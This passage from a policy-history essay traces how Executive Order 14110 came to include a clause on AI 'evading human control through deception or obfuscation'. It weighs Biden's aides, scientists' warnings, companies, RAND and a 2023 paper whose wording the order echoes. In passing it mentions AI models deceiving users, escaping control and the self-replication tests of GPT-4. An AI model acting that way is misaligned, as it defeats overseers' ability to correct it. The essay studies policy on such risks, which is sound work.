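### What worried Biden and his aides

Another explanation is that Biden cared about AI and pushed his staff to act. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) supports this with interviews given around the time he signed the order. Jeff Zients, his chief of staff, recalled Biden telling him, "We can't move at a normal government pace." Biden's cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings. On 26 October, a session scheduled for 30 minutes to finish the order ran to 70, although Biden was also dealing with a mass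 shooting in Maine and the war between Israel and Hamas.

Aides have a reason to describe the president as engaged, so this praise is weak evidence by itself. The details are more useful because they show what interested him. Reed said Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Biden wanted labels on AI-generated content and protection for older people against phone scams. He also thought the government had acted too late on social media.

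Reed had similar worries. In spring 2023 he met Tristan Harris and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, who told him that new AI tools would soon exploit holes in computer code and mimic human voices. Reed told Politico that the country had to prepare for AI's effect on "our ability to tell what's real and what's not". But he had helped to set up the center in 2018 and already knew their views, so the meeting may have strengthened his concerns more than it changed them.

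These accounts closely match the order's provisions on labelling and fraud, but not its clause on evading human control. The closest match for that clause in the interviews is the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, which Biden watched at Camp David with Reed. Reed said the president "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film's rogue AI, which sinks a submarine. The film opened in July 2023, too late to explain that spring's meetings, and Reed did not connect it to any part of the order.

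Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, gave a different account in a 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*. In an excerpt on a discussion forum, under the title *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, he said the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming" after it left office. This is the best evidence that a senior adviser had general AI in mind. But Buchanan was speaking when general AI had become an ordinary subject in Washington, and people tend to remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were. Reed's interviews are from 2023 and do not have this problem. That year he refused to rank present harms against future ones, saying his job was "to lose sleep over both".

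Obama, who in 2016 had called general AI a long way off, was involved too. The Blaze, citing NBC News, says that he and Biden discussed AI by phone in June 2023, and that Obama then advised Biden's staff on the order and helped prepare for the companies' commitments. But Biden's science advisers and aides had been working on AI for months before that call, so Obama probably supported the effort more than he started it.

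### Public warnings from scientists

Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

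If such warnings influenced the White House, officials should have started work after them or repeated their claims. The pause letter came out 13 days before the science advisers briefed Biden, but Prabhakar's demonstration, also in March, could have come before or after the letter. The order does not pause anything or mention extinction. The clearest possible sign of the warnings' influence is Biden's remark about worried scientists, made at the Air Force Academy on 1 June, two days after the extinction statement. But he said he had met such scientists, so he may have heard about the danger from them in person.

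Warnings are easier to trace in Congress. Wasil and Durgin collected a statement in which Representative Don Beyer cited Hinton's worry about human extinction and argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance was too high to ignore. They also collected the July 2023 testimony of Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, who told a Senate committee that people might lose control of AI "in as little as a few years" if developers gave a system a goal that implied keeping itself running. Senators had therefore heard this warning three months before Biden signed the order, but these statements do not show that the order's drafters got the idea from Congress.

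### A test by date: the research plan

The research plan of 23 May 2023 provides a test of some of these claims. It named existential risk from general AI a week before the extinction statement. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Takes New Steps to Advance Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research* (2023) describes the plan as the work of federal experts "with public input".

The extinction statement therefore cannot have brought the term into federal documents. An official could have heard about the statement while its organisers were collecting signatures, but somebody would then have had to change an interagency plan days before publication. ChatGPT did not prompt the revision either, because OSTP had asked for comments 301 days before ChatGPT's release.

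The test leaves much uncertain because the revision took 475 days, and someone could have added the sentence on almost any of them. ChatGPT was public for the last 174 days, the pause letter for the last 62, and the news about Hinton for the last 22. Ruling out the influence of any of these would require knowing when the sentence was written, not just when the revision began.

*Global Trends 2040*, a government forecast, had listed runaway AI as an existential risk two years before the research plan, so officials could have learned the term without an outside event. The forecasters, a member of the writing team, or the public debate of spring 2023 may have influenced the plan's use of the term.

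The test also provides little evidence about the order. The order does not use the term "existential risk", and the plan's short list of long-term risks omits models that deceive the people in charge of them. The two phrases probably have separate histories, even though both appeared within six months.

### The companies

Vice President Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on 4 May. According to the White House readout (2023), Biden "dropped by" to tell them that they were responsible for making products safe before release. A press pool report from The American Presidency Project (2023) lists Zients, Reed, the national security adviser and the heads of domestic and economic policy among the officials. That many senior people are unlikely to have attended unless AI was already a priority, so the meeting is a poor explanation for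 why it became one.

The risks discussed there do not point towards the control clause either. The White House listed risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. Harris (2023), in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, mentioned much the same dangers, along with the loss of public trust in democracy.

The follow-up mattered more than the meeting itself. According to Politico's profile of Reed, officials told the companies to return in a month with ideas for rules, and his office then worked with them on a document the companies might accept. The companies helped write the July commitments because the White House asked them to.

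The companies' own testing is a likely source for one item in those commitments, since it is easier to get companies to promise a test that one of them has already commissioned. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, it reported that the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's non-profit, had tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources, and had found it ineffective at doing so. The same subject appeared in the companies' commitments four months later, and then in the order's reporting duty.

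A more hostile version of the explanation is that companies wanted rules to shut out rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to require licences for advanced AI. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* quotes the AI researcher Deborah Raji, who warned that only some companies could cope with licensing and that it would entrench existing monopolies. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the foundation Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden big companies and so give smaller ones an advantage.

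Each has a point about a different kind of start-up. One that does not plan to build a frontier model pays nothing under a rule that applies only to such models, while its larger competitors pay. One that does plan to build a frontier model must first obtain a licence, and may run out of money while it waits. Raji's objection is strong against licensing because the second kind of start-up is the one that threatens the leaders.

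The explanation that AI companies sought regulation to keep out competitors fits poorly with the order Biden signed, which required no licences. A company that spent 333 hours a year on the order's paperwork, the upper end of the Commerce Department's estimate, would pay about $50,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. A training run at the reporting threshold would have cost roughly $100 million in computing, according to an estimate that Anderljung and other researchers published in July 2023. The paperwork would add 0.05 percent to that, too little to keep anyone out of the market. Companies may still have hoped that licensing would follow, but they did not all want it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

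### RAND, Horizon and Open Philanthropy

In October 2023 Politico described a network of AI advisers funded by Open Philanthropy, whose money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation had close ties to effective altruism and had long been concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. Critics feared that the network was drawing the attention of policymakers in Washington away from AI's present harms, perhaps to the benefit of leading AI companies.

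If this explanation is right, people in the network should have had access to the drafters, and their proposals should appear in the text. The evidence is strongest for RAND, a large research organisation. Its president, Jason Matheny, had co-chaired the task force on the 2016 research plan. According to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), he also led White House policy on technology and national security before joining RAND in July 2022. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, to spend as Matheny saw fit.

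Politico reported that December that RAND staff had helped draft the order. The fullest account of their role among the sources used here is a letter to Matheny from Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Citing Politico, Cruz wrote that RAND's senior information scientist and others supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, which contained the reporting duty. Cruz is a partisan source, and much of his letter accuses Biden of censorship. But RAND's spokesman also acknowledged a role, saying it had made initial recommendations for some provisions.

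Cruz also wrote that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, had given a Senate panel in September. But Alstott testified less than six weeks before Biden signed the order, when the drafting was well advanced. His recommendations may have shaped the order, or he may have recommended measures he knew it would include.

RAND's employees disagreed about the funding. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter, reported that some feared RAND had become a vehicle for effective altruism. An AI researcher told Politico, as quoted by Liberty Nation, that RAND had gone beyond technical assistance and become an "influence operation" by being the "initial recommender for key provisions". RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, answered that its job was to research important topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank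 RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). He also told Politico that strict guidelines kept funders from influencing RAND's conclusions.

The dispute over money is partly irrelevant. Matheny had worked on existential risk years before the grants, so Open Philanthropy did not need to change his mind. Its money probably gave him more staff with time to write proposals. That is still a form of influence, because a civil rights group without such a grant would have had fewer people to write them.

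The evidence for Horizon's influence is much weaker. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had given nearly $3 million, placed fellows in Senate offices, think tanks, and the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or pursue particular policies. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but said it also valued ideological diversity. Politico's story is mostly about Congress and does not report that a Horizon fellow helped draft the order.

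Advisers of this kind were already in the White House before the subject became prominent. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that Matheny brought in Buchanan from CSET, the Georgetown research centre that Matheny had founded with Open Philanthropy's money. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it monthly. Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He worked on the chip controls of October 2022, but the *Blueprint* published that month did not discuss general AI. Having worried advisers in the White House was evidently not enough to get the subject into the administration's main text on AI risk.

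An earlier case also suggests that outside funding can put people in an office without determining what the office publishes. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture, indirectly paid some staff at OSTP. Schmidt's own commission on AI had been preoccupied with beating China, but OSTP went on to write a document about discrimination, privacy and the right to appeal to a person.

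### A phrase from July 2023

The best clue to the order's wording is in a research paper. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed rules for highly capable models that might endanger public safety, and listed examples of dangerous capabilities. Three of their four examples reappear in the order's definition, in the same sequence:

| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 |
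|---|---|
| Letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons | Substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons |
| Highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals | Not among the examples |
| "Unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" | "Powerful offensive cyber operations" |
| "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "Evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |
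| 10^26 operations as a possible threshold | 10^26 operations as the interim threshold for reporting |

The matching threshold proves little, because people tend to set such limits at powers of ten, and only two or three of those would have been sensible in 2023. The last example is stronger evidence. "Through means of" is a clumsy way to say "through" or "by", and two groups of writers are unlikely to have attached it to the same pair of nouns by chance. Either the order's drafters took the wording from the paper, perhaps through an intermediary, or the wording in both documents comes from an earlier text.

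If the drafters took the wording from the paper, the paper also helps clarify who is doing the evading. Anderljung and colleagues explain in a footnote that they mean future AI systems with "the ability and the propensity to deceive their users", so they were writing about the model's own behaviour. NIST's later reading, in which bad actors use a model to hide what they are doing, would then have lost the original meaning. However, the drafters added "or oversight" and wrote "permitting the evasion", which no longer requires the model to have any propensity to evade.

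The paper's 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers. They thanked Clark of Anthropic and two senior figures at Open Philanthropy, among others, for comments. The paper is therefore hard to attribute to company influence or philanthropic influence alone. None of its authors listed RAND as an employer, so the similarity of wording and the reports about RAND are separate pieces of evidence. Both suggest that specialists in advanced AI supplied text that officials then adapted.

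The paper itself warned that rules informed by companies' expertise could end up "biased towards pro-industry positions", and that licensing could concentrate power in the companies with licences. It still presented licensing as an option, and Alstott had sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff that spring. The order did not mention licensing, which shows a limit to these specialists' influence, though a modest one, because Biden would probably have needed Congress to create a licensing system.

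Officials also had a political reason to keep the clause once somebody had suggested it. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023), attributed the vast scale of the 111-page order partly to an attempt to "paper over" tension between rival factions on AI. Labour and civil rights groups had pressed the White House to deal with present harms. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who had lobbied for a continued focus on biased algorithms, was "thrilled" with the result. Keeping the 14 words on evading control had no political downside in an order that offered something to everyone, and removing them would have annoyed one of the factions.

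### The British summit

Biden signed the order two days before the AI Safety Summit opened in Britain, and Harris announced the AI Safety Institute in London on the first day. The administration seems to have wanted new measures to present at the summit. Boak and O'Brien noted at the time that British prime minister Rishi Sunak wanted to make his country a centre for AI safety, and that other governments were racing to write their own rules.

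Sunak did not announce the Bletchley summit until June 2023. By then Biden had met the chief executives and the research plan was out, so the summit cannot have caused the rise in attention. It may well have determined the date of the executive order and hurried the final drafting. The Bletchley Declaration also differs from the order in vocabulary, referring to "issues of control" without mentioning deception or obfuscation.

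Diplomacy better explains the institute. Sunak had announced a British one on 26 October, six days before Harris spoke, and the order did not establish an American counterpart. American officials could have planned theirs earlier, but given the timing, they probably at least wanted to match Britain's announcement.

### How the explanations rank

On this evidence, the explanations rank as follows, with 1 as the best supported:

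| Explanation | Why the subject rose | Why the order used this wording |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 1 | 5 |
| Biden and his aides | 2 | 4 |
| Scientists' public warnings | 3 | 3 |
| Companies | 4 | 2 |
| Advisers and outside specialists | 5 | 1 |
| The British summit | 6 | 6 |

The two rankings are almost the reverse of each other. A president who has just watched a demonstration can demand action within weeks, but his staff then need definitions, and they tend to use ones that specialists have already written. This is also why the research plans since 2016 influenced the order less than one might expect. They kept long-term safety on the federal agenda, but the drafters' phrase resembles one in a paper then three months old much more than anything in the plans.

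The evidence for first place in each column is strong, though first place on wording depends on treating the paper's authors and RAND's staff as one group. If the paper were counted as the companies' work, companies would come close to first on wording. Warnings could deserve a higher place on why the subject rose, since private conversations with worried scientists would leave little public evidence. Most participants' accounts come from a few officials who spoke to reporters, and the people who wrote the text of Section 4 have said little.

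### Records that could settle it

Dated drafts of Section 4 would be the most useful evidence. If the phrase about deception appears in a draft from before July 2023, the drafters did not get it from the published paper. If it first appears in an email from RAND, that would show who suggested it, but not where RAND found it. Agencies' comments on the drafts should show whether anyone objected to the clause or tried to define its terms. For the research plan, a draft from before 30 November 2022 that already named existential risk would rule out ChatGPT's release as a cause of that phrase.

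The public can request some of these documents now. The Freedom of Information Act covers the Commerce Department and OSTP, and the *Washington Examiner* used it to get papers on Buchanan's hiring. RAND is private, but Cruz asked it in a letter to explain its part in the order and name everyone who had worked on it. Biden's own White House records open to requests in January 2030, five years after he left office, though he can keep some confidential advice closed for up to 12 years. Memoirs by Reed, Prabhakar or Buchanan may come sooner and could explain why officials wanted the clause, which tracked changes in a draft would not show. Readers would still have to check the memoirs against the drafts.
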